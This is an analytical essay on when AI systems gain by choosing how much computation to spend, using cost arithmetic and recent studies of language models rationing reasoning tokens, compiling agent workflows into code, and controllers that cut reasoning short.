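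A fixed budget leads to the same pattern. Suppose the company can spend a set average amount per question and wants as many right answers as possible. With 1 cent it has to use the cheap procedure on every question, and with 10 cents it can use the costly one on every question, so sorting gains nothing in either case. With 2.8 cents, it can afford the costly procedure on a fifth of its questions. Choosing the hard ones gives 92% right answers, compared with 82.7% if that fifth is chosen at random. But if the cap applies to each question separately, any cap under 10 cents rules out the costly procedure, and the company has no use for a selector.

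### How long to spend on the choice

The examples above treat the selector's cost as given, but a designer can often choose it, and a selector that runs longer will usually sort inputs better. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, call this choice the metareasoning-partition problem. They argue that a program can gain a great deal by reasoning about what kind of problem solving to do, or how much, before it carries out a solution. But the resources it uses for that reasoning are no longer available for the solution.

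Suppose the software company's selector misjudges half of each kind of question if it does no computing, and each cent spent on computing halves its error rate. The best amount to spend is about 2.5 cents a question. The selector then misjudges about 9% of each kind and gains 1.7 cents a question after its own cost. At 6 cents a question it would misjudge fewer than 1%, but it would lose half a cent, because even perfect selection is worth only 5.6 cents.

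If the price of computing doubles, the best selector does about a quarter less computing, and its gain hardly changes, at 1.8 cents. If the price halves, the best selector does about 30% more computing but loses 0.3 cents a question, because perfect selection is worth only 2 cents at that price. The company should then run the costly procedure on every question.

This selector is useless when computing is cheap because it only saves computing that the costly procedure would otherwise use. The middle band is therefore a result about choosing how much to compute. When a program instead chooses between methods that work best on different inputs, choosing may still be useful however cheap computing becomes.

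A designer should judge a selector by its average gain over all the questions it will handle. The software company's selector loses money on almost every hard question, because the company would have used the expensive procedure anyway and now pays for the selector too. The selector is worthwhile only because it saves money on easy questions.

### How many procedures to choose between

A selector with more procedures to choose from can match the computation to the input more closely, but choosing takes more work. A version of this tradeoff arises in psychology, where many psychologists hold *dual-process* theories, in which people have a fast way of deciding that makes more errors and a slow way that is more accurate. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) asked whether a bounded-optimal agent would have such a pair. Because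 exact optimal metareasoning is too hard to carry out, they suggest that an agent could approximate it by choosing among a small, fixed set of systems that do different amounts of computing.

Milli and colleagues examined an agent making a single choice between two alternatives and an agent planning a series of actions in a Markov decision process, the model that Hay and colleagues adapted to describe a program's own computation. They found that the best number of decision-making systems depends on how variable the environment is and how much of the agent's resources metareasoning uses. When two systems are best, the pair consists of a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one.

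Milli, Lieder and Griffiths returned to the problem four years later in *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021). They present the two-system mind as a possible compromise between the flexibility of having several systems and the time and effort needed to choose between them. They report that, under a plausible range of conditions, the best design combines one system that doesn't deliberate with a more accurate one that does.

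A small calculation shows why a short menu of runs can be best. Suppose each question needs between 0 and 10 cents of computing, all amounts equally likely, and a run gives the right answer only if it costs at least that much. Assume that a right answer is worth enough to justify the most expensive run, and that the selector can identify the cheapest run on the menu that is sufficient. The best menu then spaces the runs evenly by cost.

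| Runs on the menu | Lengths | Average computing per question | Saved by the last run added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¢ | 10.0¢ | |
| 2 | 5¢, 10¢ | 7.5¢ | 2.50¢ |
| 3 | 3.3¢, 6.7¢, 10¢ | 6.7¢ | 0.83¢ |
| 4 | 2.5¢, 5¢, 7.5¢, 10¢ | 6.25¢ | 0.42¢ |

A program that gave every question exactly the computation it needed would use 5 cents on average. Two runs achieve half of the possible saving, and each further run adds less. The pattern is similar in Gwern's example of the two queues, though there two options might capture most of the benefit. If each additional run adds between 0.83 and 2.5 cents a question to the selector's cost, the company should have two runs. Above 2.5 cents, it should have a single run and no selector.

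As Milli and colleagues describe, choosing a run for each question saves more when the questions vary more in how much computing they need. When the needs were spread from 0 to 10 cents, a selector costing 1 cent per question was worth installing. If every question needs between 8 and 10 cents, offering a 9-cent run alongside the 10-cent one saves only half a cent per question on average. That is less than the selector costs, so the company should give every question the 10-cent run.

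Other models of limited agents also lead to designs with a separate selector, though they measure the limits differently. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) splits a decision into steps and distributes them among several agents, each of which can process only so much information. The best arrangements tend to be hierarchies in which "manager" units at the top leave all the work to "worker" units at the bottom. How the arrangements compare depends heavily on the limits assumed for each unit. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) derives two pathways without assuming a fixed limit on computing. It uses a measure related to algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour), and its second pathway lets the agent work around constraints on its capacity.

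## When it is cheaper to pay in advance than at each use

The software company in the last section already had two procedures and only had to choose between them. But someone has to find and tune a procedure before it can be used, and that can cost more than the procedure saves.

Let F be the cost of preparation, d the computing that the prepared procedure saves on each use compared with working out the answer afresh, and l the value of the quality lost on each use. The company gains d − l per use, so it recovers its money after

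$$n^* = \frac{F}{d - l}$$

uses. If l is as large as d, it never does.

Suppose preparation costs $50,000, and the result saves 2 cents of computing per question but loses half a cent's worth of accuracy. The company then needs about 3.3 million questions to break even. At 10,000 questions a day that takes eleven months, and at 500 a day it takes 18 years. If the company changes its products every six months and has to repeat the preparation each time, it loses about $23,000 per round even at 10,000 questions a day. If the lost accuracy is worth 1.5 cents per question instead of half a cent, the break-even point triples to 10 million questions.

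Falling computing prices make preparation less worthwhile, because d shrinks while l stays the same. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that the cost of running language models falls roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the 2-cent saving would drop to half a cent in about seven months, after which computing each answer afresh would be cheaper. The company would have to receive about 8.6 million questions in those seven months to recover its $50,000. Trooskens and colleagues conclude the opposite, because businesses' use of language models is growing faster than prices are falling. But that growth helps the company only if it is in the task the company prepared for.

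### Learning and search in board games

A program that plays a board game can search through possible moves during the game, or learn beforehand which moves tend to be good. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing itself, and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Jones then had snapshots play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, ten times more computing during training made up for about fifteen times less during play, until the search tree was down to a single position.

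Suppose a program that cost $1,000 to train uses 1 cent of search per move. Spending $10,000 on training instead would cut the search to a fifteenth of a cent per move, and the extra $9,000 would pay for itself after about 960,000 moves. But if Jones's rate holds between those two training budgets, spending about $3,050 on training would bring the total cost for that many moves to $5,650, compared with $10,600 for either of the others. The total is lowest when training costs about 1.2 times as much as all the search that follows.

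Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might arise. A program that will play only a few games therefore won't use most of what it would learn from extra training.

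In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a chess program that plays without any search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. In a game, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining any replies.

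The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish it learned from. In a tournament between programs, its rating was 2299 and Stockfish's was 2711, a gap at which the weaker player can expect about 9% of the points. It also needed some help from search. In winning positions, it tended to switch between several moves that all looked certain to win, so the program played Stockfish's move when the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

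Stockfish had to analyse about 530 million positions to produce the training data. Even if training and running the network took no computing, the network would have to choose about 530 million moves to save as much Stockfish time as producing the data took. It may save nothing, since Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as impractically slow. Training a policy to replace search saves computing overall only if running the policy takes less computing than the search did.

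### Moving a language model's reasoning into its training

In *distillation*, a developer trains a model to reproduce the output of a slower process. That process can be the model's own reasoning, which the developer hopes the model can later skip.

*General Decision Models* (2026) describes a direct way to do this for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The model reasons about each training question twice, and the researchers record the probability it gives each answer after reasoning. They then train the same model to give those probabilities at its first answer token, with no reasoning beforehand. If the training succeeds, a single step replaces the chain of reasoning. The training doesn't use the correct answers, so the model can also learn its own mistakes.

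Distillation can make a model's output longer. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), one model's answers with its reasoning mode switched off averaged 3,719 tokens before training. After the model learned from a version of itself that reasoned, they averaged between 16,500 and 18,600 tokens, about as long as the original model's answers with reasoning switched on. Stray end-of-reasoning markers also began to appear, which suggests that the model had moved its reasoning into the answer. An operator who paid for this training to save tokens would have made d negative.

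The method in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) leaves the model unchanged. It condenses long solutions into short "skill cards" once, in advance, then retrieves a few for each new question to guide the model towards a direct solution. Preparation costs less because it involves no training, but the operator still pays for the cards and some reasoning on every use.

Some tasks have no useful reasoning to distil. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compares language models with and without reasoning on judging the sentiment of a text. On film reviews, the average F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, was 86.7 with reasoning and 91.5 without it. On Amazon reviews, the averages were 71.3 and 74.9. Reasoning helped more reliably with recognising complex emotions, where it lowered the score in only 14% of comparisons. For film reviews, l is negative on average, and the operator's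 only preparation cost is running the test that shows this.

### Turning an agent into code

Many companies use language models as agents, which choose an action, read the result and repeat until the job is done. If an agent takes nearly the same steps every time, a model can write those steps once as ordinary code, which then runs without the model.

Trooskens and colleagues compared writing code once with asking a model at each request, on 400 tasks in which a program has to turn a plain-language request into the right call to another piece of software. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and asking the model took 552 tokens per request, so they calculate that the code uses fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests. The code failed its accuracy check in 4% of tasks. Five of the nine authors work for a company, XY.AI Labs.

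Their break-even formula is the one above without l, and it counts only tokens. At the prices they use, 9,600 tokens cost about 37 cents. But someone also has to write the specification the model works from and the expected results its code must match. If that takes $500 of an engineer's time, the code must be used about 23,000 times to break even.

The same is true of websites. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, estimates that an agent would cost $150 to carry out a five-step task 500 times, or $15 with heavy caching, whereas a model can write a reusable script for less than 10 cents. Even a 9-cent script pays for itself by its fourth run compared with the cached agent. But Chundru has a person approve each script before it runs, and if that takes five minutes at $30 an hour, the script has to last for 87 runs to pay for itself. Between 80% and 94% of attempts to write a script succeeded,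 depending on the task. If a web page changes and the script fails, the model is meant to repair it, but Chundru, who works for the firm Selfotix, did not study how often this would happen.

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write complete game-playing programs. The model revised each program based on how well it played, about 89 times per game on average. Across 16 one-player games, the finished programs averaged 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, though they did better than the reasoning model in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640. However, each game needed its own program, and Lou and colleagues did not try this with two-player games, where a good move depends on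 the opponent and often requires search during play.

Code can also apply one set of rules to any number of cases. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model writes rules for assessing company founders, and a computer then applies them. Using the model costs the same for 1,000 founders as for 100,000.

Some steps are hard to handle this way. *Auto* (2026) examines 560 steps taken by agents and finds that 87.1% gave repeatable outputs. The steps that sorted or routed items were fully repeatable, but only 17.5% of those that wrote summaries were. One extraction step gave the same output every time, but the system's tools still couldn't build code for it because the output was a structured record instead of a simple label.

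### Eight months in a cloud network

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in use at Microsoft for handling cloud network faults. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, using between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, and the system records the agent's steps. After at least ten successful runs, nearly all with the same sequence of actions, the system can switch that kind of fault to a hybrid workflow, which calls a model only at certain steps and uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. After 50 more successes and a human review, it can switch to code that uses no tokens.

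Over eight months, the share of runs handled entirely by code rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% were hybrid, and 25% still needed the agent. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison, but the figures are consistent with each other. If an agent run takes 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000, the new mix averages 8,400 tokens, a reduction of 72%. Almost 90% of the remaining tokens go to the quarter of incidents that the agent still handles, so writing code for more of the common faults would save little more.

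Preparing this way costs less than the $50,000 example because the company had to pay for the agent's early runs anyway. The agent fixes faults during those runs, which also show what the code should do. But a fault that occurs once a month would take five years to reach the final stage, assuming it didn't change in the meantime.

### What is lost on unfamiliar inputs

A prepared procedure usually does worst on inputs its designer didn't foresee. Suppose it loses half a cent's worth of accuracy on a familiar question and 20 cents' worth on an unfamiliar one. Once about 8% of questions are unfamiliar, the average loss equals the 2-cent saving.

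Measuring this loss requires inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. Ruoss and colleagues tested their chess network on games from the month after its training games, so most positions were new but the style of play was the same. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a harder test of a similar network, using positions very unlike its training data and variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, where one side has a crowd of pawns. The network reliably made legal moves, but it adapted its strategy only partly, and programs that search adapted better.

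The size of the loss also depended on the opponent. Against players on Lichess, a chess website, the network was nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a rating of 2895 against people on the same site but only 2299 against other programs. They suspect that programs take more advantage of its occasional mistakes, but they also note that people resign lost games and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. A company could similarly underestimate l if it tests a procedure only on easy cases.

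Training for shortened reasoning has worked better. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models to answer when their reasoning stops early, then tests them on benchmarks not used in training. The trained models did better than the original models when both could reason only briefly, and about the same when both could reason longer. The researchers report results from the best trained model for each design, which may overstate the benefit.

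Trooskens and colleagues measured a much larger loss on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors. Code that found the key fields by matching text patterns got 20.3% of them exactly right, compared with 80.0% for a language model. They report this gap as 80 percentage points, but it is 59.7. If a model call costs 2 cents, the pattern-matching code can't recover its cost once a correct set of fields is worth more than about 3.4 cents. Code that fixes the order of the steps but calls a model to read each field matched the model's 80.0%, with less than half the typical delay.

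Malik describes a loss that was easier to deal with, in which a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the code written for the old format failed. The system detected the failure, returned to the hybrid workflow so that a model could read the new format, and later promoted the code again. A failure like this requires a few extra model calls, but nobody may notice if code copies the wrong name from an invoice. To catch such errors, a company could run the slower procedure on a random 1% of inputs and compare the answers. In the $50,000 example, this would raise the break-even point only from 3.33 to 3.38 million questions.

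### A program too small for one lasting design

Preparation also takes memory. Russell and Subramanian point out that a learning agent whose program is too small for one lasting design may have to use designs that suit the near future and keep rewriting itself. It then has to repeat the preparation with each rewrite.

Suppose a small device has room for 20 workflows but meets 60 kinds of fault over the year, a different 20 every four months. It has to replace its whole set each time the faults change. If replacing the set costs $500 and the workflows save a net 1.5 cents per fault, the replacement is worthwhile only if the device handles more than 33,000 faults in each four-month period. With fewer faults, it would be cheaper to use one general procedure that works out each answer afresh, if the device has room for one. A device with three times the memory could keep all 60 workflows and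 pay for each once.

Limited memory can favour computing in advance rather than at run time. Trooskens and colleagues' model writes functions of only 20 to 50 lines, which could run on a device far too small to hold a language model.

Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs should stay stable over fairly wide changes in a machine's speed and size. They make an exception for machines so small that a slight change alters the best design, and machines powerful enough to compute perfect decisions in time. They note that an agent's learning may affect the situations it meets later. If a shop's service learns to pay small refunds without checking the claims, the shop may soon receive more false ones and would have to prepare a new rule.

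### Which tasks repay preparation

Preparation is most worthwhile when a task is common and stable, and least worthwhile when the same number of uses is spread over many kinds of task. If a procedure costs $500 to prepare and saves 1.5 cents per use, as before, 50,000 questions of one kind would repay the cost and leave $250. If those questions were divided evenly among 1,000 kinds, each procedure would save only 75 cents of its $500 cost.

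Language models may make procedures so cheap to write that many rarer tasks become worth preparing for. Trooskens and colleagues' preparation cost of 37 cents would pay for itself even on a task with only 50 uses. Those uses would not save enough to cover an engineer's time to specify and check the code, so preparation can spread to rare tasks only as far as companies can automate the checking or do without it. New problems still need a system that can work out an answer. Trooskens and colleagues recommend agents for open-ended tasks where the system has to discover the steps as it goes.

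Computing an answer at run time is different from deciding at run time how much to compute. A company whose questions are always new could give each one the same 10-cent run. It would do all its reasoning at run time, but with a fixed procedure. Malik's system, however, has a selector that sends each incident to the cheapest workflow available for that kind of fault.

The gains from a selector must also cover the cost of preparing it. The selector whose errors halved with each cent of computing gained the software company 1.7 cents a question. If training it had cost $50,000, the company would need about 2.9 million questions to recover that cost.

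## How well current language models ration their own computing

The software company's selector was no longer worth using once it misjudged about 35% of questions of each kind, but that error rate was an assumption. In a language model, the selector is often the same network that answers the questions, and only testing can show how well it chooses.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, used exams to test how well language models ration their computing. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, stated the points for each question, and set a single budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The model saw all the questions at once and could take them in any order, skip some or come back to them. It then gave its final answers in a separate step that didn't count towards the budget. The researchers made 50 exams of each length and gave the same exams to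 every model, varying the order of the questions and the points.

Fan and colleagues tested seven models. Five were open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the two strongest were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. To measure how many tokens each model used on each question, they split its reasoning at the labels Q1, Q2 and so on, and counted the text after each label toward that question. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

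| Tokens spent on a question, correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Its difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Its points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In the 20-question exams, the five open-weight models did substantial work on 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on only 23%. The models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency was weaker in longer exams, where planning mattered more. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models keep working on a hard question once they have started it, rather than setting tokens aside for it in advance.

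Each model also answered every question on its own, with up to 40,960 tokens. In ten-question exams with randomly assigned points and the easy questions first, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the model had got wrong even with that budget. The share ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model. Some of this was unavoidable, because a model can't be sure beforehand that it will fail, and one failure doesn't prove that it could never answer the question.

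The models' failure to use the points is harder to excuse, because the points were in the prompt. In a second set of exams, about the output of short computer programs, the budget covered roughly three typical questions, and the correlation between the tokens spent on a question and its points averaged 0.02. If 20 such questions took equal work and carried random points from 1 to 15, the three most valuable would be worth about 14 points each, compared with 8 for three picked at random. The models took the questions almost exactly in the order given, so a script that sorted them by points beforehand, the simplest kind of compiled control rule, would capture most of the difference.

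When the easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points out of 100. Most of the smaller models scored about the same in either order, and Qwen3-32B tended to start from the end.

### Self-allocation against an equal split

The study's most useful result for designers comes from a comparison with a fixed rule. Fan and colleagues divided the budget equally among the exam questions, gave each model one question at a time, and let it use only that question's share. Harder questions carried more points, and the order was random.

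| Questions in the exam | Average gain from self-allocation | Models that did better with self-allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.6 points | 4 of 7 |
| 10 | −0.4 points | 3 of 7 |
| 20 | −5.0 points | 0 of 7 |

The points are percentages of the maximum score. A loss of 5.0 points is large because the open-weight models averaged 13% to 28% under these conditions across the three exam lengths.

Fan and colleagues warn that the equal split not only fixed each question's share but also stopped the questions from interfering with one another, because the model no longer had 20 of them in its prompt. Some of the five points may therefore be due to reduced interference. On the other hand, the scoring probably helped self-allocation, because the hard questions were worth the most and a small equal share cuts off work on them.

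Splitting tokens equally can work well because no single question can use up much of the budget. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for a 20-question exam in which ten questions need 300 tokens each and the other ten need 3,000 each. If it gives every question 300 tokens, it gets the ten that need only 300 right. If it instead takes the questions in random order and finishes each before starting the next, it gets about three right on average before the tokens run out.

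But if every question needs 1,000 tokens, splitting the budget equally yields no correct answers, while working through the questions in order yields six. A designer who had looked at past exams would cap each question at 300 tokens in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and would let unused tokens carry over. The equal split that Fan and colleagues tested was untuned and did not carry over unused tokens, yet it beat all seven models on the longest exams.

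### Asking a model to plan, and training it to

When Fan and colleagues added an instruction to plan token use, the open-weight models worked on 54% of the questions in the 20-question exams instead of 40%. But the average correlation between the tokens used on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The models spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the questions that were worth more. Telling the models that they could skip questions helped less, and suggesting that they recheck answers didn't help. According to Fan and colleagues, a related test, TRIAGE (Nazi and Dipta, 2026), has the model commit to a plan before it starts, whereas their own exams let a model change course.

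Training has more effect. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer sets of three mathematics problems in order, writing at most 1,024 tokens in total. For each problem, the model either skips it or first writes a tag predicting whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from its own successful attempts, with the tags corrected to match the number of tokens it used. If it fails a problem on every attempt, it learns to skip that problem. In the second stage, it practises on whole sets of problems by reinforcement learning, and earns a point for a problem only if the answer is right and the tag is accurate.

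Zhao and colleagues tested the model at the budget used in training and at half that budget. Their "hard" sets put the difficult problems near the front. The scores below are out of 3.

| | Medium, 1,024 tokens | Medium, 512 tokens | Hard, 1,024 tokens | Hard, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained on correct answers only, without tags | **1.21** | 0.80 | **1.19** | 0.68 |
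| ROI-Reasoning | 1.13 | **0.97** | 1.12 | **0.93** |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 417% comes from the last column, where the best prompting method for the same model scored 0.18. At 1,024 tokens, the model did slightly better without cost tags, so training on whole sets under a budget was enough there. The tags helped at 512 tokens, a budget that neither version had been trained on.

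Some of the improvement evidently came from the model getting better at answering sets of problems, rather than from rationing. With 4,096 tokens for three problems, the budget hardly matters, but the trained model still scored 1.13 on the hard sets, compared with 0.64 for the untrained one. Training therefore added 0.49 to the score at 4,096 tokens and 0.78 at 512, which suggests that a little over a third of the gain at the tighter budget came from allocating tokens better.

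The effect of problem order is clearer evidence that the model learned to ration. At 512 tokens, before training, the model scored 0.55 with the easiest problem first and 0.15 on the hard sets. After training, it scored 1.08 and 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, a comparison model several hundred times larger that did not receive this training, fell from 1.53 to 0.49.

Zhao and colleagues count every token the model writes against the budget, including the tags, but not the computing used for training. Their main comparisons are with other prompts and models, not with an equal split of the budget.

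### A second model as controller

A designer can also leave the solving model unchanged and have another model direct it. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to supervise a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. At natural breaks in the reasoning, the controller reads the latest step and either lets the reasoner continue, asks for a more concise derivation, tells it to skip to the shortest remaining route, or tells it to finish and answer. Every action except letting it continue adds one stock sentence to the reasoner's text, and the controller never helps with the problem itself.

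In training, the controller gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 point for a wrong one. Among correct attempts at the same problem, the shortest earns a bonus of half a point and the longest earns none. The controller therefore can't gain by stopping early with a wrong answer. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the set of competition problems used in earlier tests, the controller let the reasoner continue less than 1% of the time before training and 77% of the time afterward.

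On four mathematics and science tests, the controller raised the reasoner's average accuracy from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut its token use by 47%. The controller also worked on other reasoners without further training. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.0% to 74.1% and cut its token use by 54%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it cut token use by 46% with almost no change in accuracy.

These results beat some simple fixed procedures. Wen and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter reasoner scores 47.2% and saves 65% of the tokens when instructed to answer without written reasoning. Giving that instruction on a random 72% of problems would save as many tokens as the controller does but score only about 49%.

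Stopping rules with preset criteria are stronger alternatives to MetaCtrl. One such rule, ASAG, uses the model's confidence and attention pattern to estimate whether more reasoning is likely to help. On Qwen3-14B it scored 74.0%, almost the same as MetaCtrl, but saved only 27% of the tokens. Wen and colleagues took ASAG's figures from its original paper, so the comparison doesn't show how many tokens ASAG could save if it were tuned to use fewer.

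Some of the accuracy gains may also be fragile. Of the five reward settings that Wen and colleagues tried, only the one they adopted improved accuracy on every test they compared. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, that setting raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The other four settings lowered it to between 30.7% and 44.0%.

Larger models did worse as controllers when they had not been trained for the job. Wen and colleagues tested several, each directing the same 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

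| Controller | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 2,857 | 73.5% | 7,279 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.4% | 1,326 | 53.0% | 1,767 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 78.2% | 1,605 | 48.8% | 2,507 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.6% | 1,781 | 68.7% | 2,892 |
| MetaCtrl | 88.0% | 1,644 | 74.7% | 3,036 |

GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen-3.8-Max cut difficult reasoning short too often. On AMC, GPT-5.6-Luna is a better controller than MetaCtrl only if a right answer is worth less than about 5,800 tokens. The real threshold would be lower, because a large controller's tokens usually cost more than a small one's. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, all three untrained controllers improved the reasoner's accuracy.

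The token counts include what the controller writes but not what it reads. Wen and colleagues also measured the total time for each answer, which includes the controller's reading time. When Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B shared one processor with the controller, answers took between 49% and 73% less time than without it, so the controller saved more time than it used.

Training the controller also uses tokens. The researchers used 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each, so a single pass takes 60,000 attempts, or about 99 million tokens if each attempt uses 1,644 tokens, as on MATH-500. The trained controller saves 1,213 tokens per MATH-500 problem, so an operator would need to run it on about 81,000 such problems to recover the tokens used in that pass. The same controller can work with several reasoners, which makes this easier.

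### Long tasks with room to spend

Agents that work on one task for hundreds of steps have to make a different kind of choice. They must decide whether to repair an earlier attempt, check it, start again or stop. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, let a controller reason about that choice at length. It works in a cycle of four stages:

1. It updates a short summary of what the run has established.
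2. It proposes possible next steps, without seeing the remaining budget.
3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost, given what remains.
4. It writes instructions for one or more workers and chooses which earlier results each of them should see.

This counts as runtime metareasoning because of the third stage, though the model estimates value in words rather than with a formula. Nobody trained the controller for this role. The workers are calls to the same model or coding agents built on it.

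Dahal and colleagues compared the four-stage controller with a "direct control" agent, which has the same workers but chooses each action in one step from the full history of the run. They tested both with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four benchmarks. They allowed 100 model calls for each reasoning problem and 1,200 for ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program by reading its documentation and running the original. The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons.

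| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | +8.6 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | +6.7 | +3.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| LongCoT-mini (long chains of reasoning) | +9.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| ProgramBench | +1.8 | +7.8 | +1.9 | +3.8 |

Some of these gains are very small. A gain of 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 is three puzzles out of 120, and a gain of 1.3 points on the 30 proof problems is less than half a problem. Dahal and colleagues say that the results don't establish significance for every difference. Luck alone is still unlikely to make all 12 comparisons favour the same side, though they share models and problems and so aren't independent.

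One likely reason for the improvement is that the controller recognised good work better than the workers did. For Gemini's proofs, the workers' own confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the summary and the controller's access to memory together, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most.

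The comparison counted controller calls and worker calls against the same budget, but it didn't match the two agents on tokens or time, and they used different amounts of the budget. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls and passed 63.7% of the tests. The four-stage design used nearly all of its calls, roughly 850 to 1,000 more than direct control, and passed 71.5%, a gain of 7.8 points. If a program's value is proportional to the share of tests it passes, the extra calls are worthwhile only when a perfect program is worth more than about 11,000 to 13,000 calls.

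The design also did worse than direct control when calls were scarce. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, it passed 56.6% of the tests, compared with 62.7% for direct control, because the controller had used up calls that the workers needed. More deliberation could hurt at larger budgets too. In the chess part of LongCoT-mini, the design again did worse, apparently because rechecking sometimes overturned correct answers.

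### What a fair fixed rule would look like

These experiments suggest that untrained models are better at using extra computing than at rationing a small amount. On long exams, the models used up their budgets on the early questions. The untrained supervisors stopped difficult reasoning too soon, and the four-stage controller lost at its smallest budget with two of the three models. Training improved rationing in small models, at least on tests fairly similar to the training task.

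Only the exam study compared a model's division of a shared budget with a fixed division. The other three used different baselines and counted different costs:

| Design | Main baseline | Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahal and colleagues | Another agent that directs itself | All model calls | Tokens and time per call |
| Wen and colleagues | The same reasoner alone, and other ways of shortening its reasoning | Tokens written by both models; time, separately | Training; the price difference between the two models' tokens |
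| Zhao and colleagues | The same model with various prompts | All tokens written | Training |

None of the three was compared with a fixed rule tuned as carefully as the selector. For MetaCtrl, a suitable baseline would be a single limit on reasoning tokens, chosen on past problems for the same reasoner, which must answer when it reaches the limit. For ROI-Reasoning, it would be a limit for each problem, with unused tokens carried forward. The model run under that rule should first have the same practice on sets of problems, because otherwise gains from the practice would be attributed to the selector. The earlier model with three reasoning modes passed a test of this sort.

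The four-stage controller might be compared with a fixed routine in which the workers make several independent attempts, check them and repair the best one. The routine should have the same budget, measured in money rather than in calls, because a controller's long reasoning and a worker's short reply each count as one call but can differ greatly in price. The routine should also spend its whole budget, which the direct control agent does not do.

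Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, proposes similar standards for systems that start computing before the whole input has arrived. Designers should test a new policy against a rule they state in advance and against the strongest alternative already in use. They should also count any checks the policy runs and any work it abandons as part of the resources it uses. The paper reports no results from language models.

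## What cost pressure has selected in deployed AI products

Companies that offer language models to the public have very large computing bills and can try out designs on real customers. If letting a program choose its own computation saves money, their products should show it. ChatGPT is a good test case because its maker, OpenAI, publishes dated notes on changes to it.

### The router in ChatGPT

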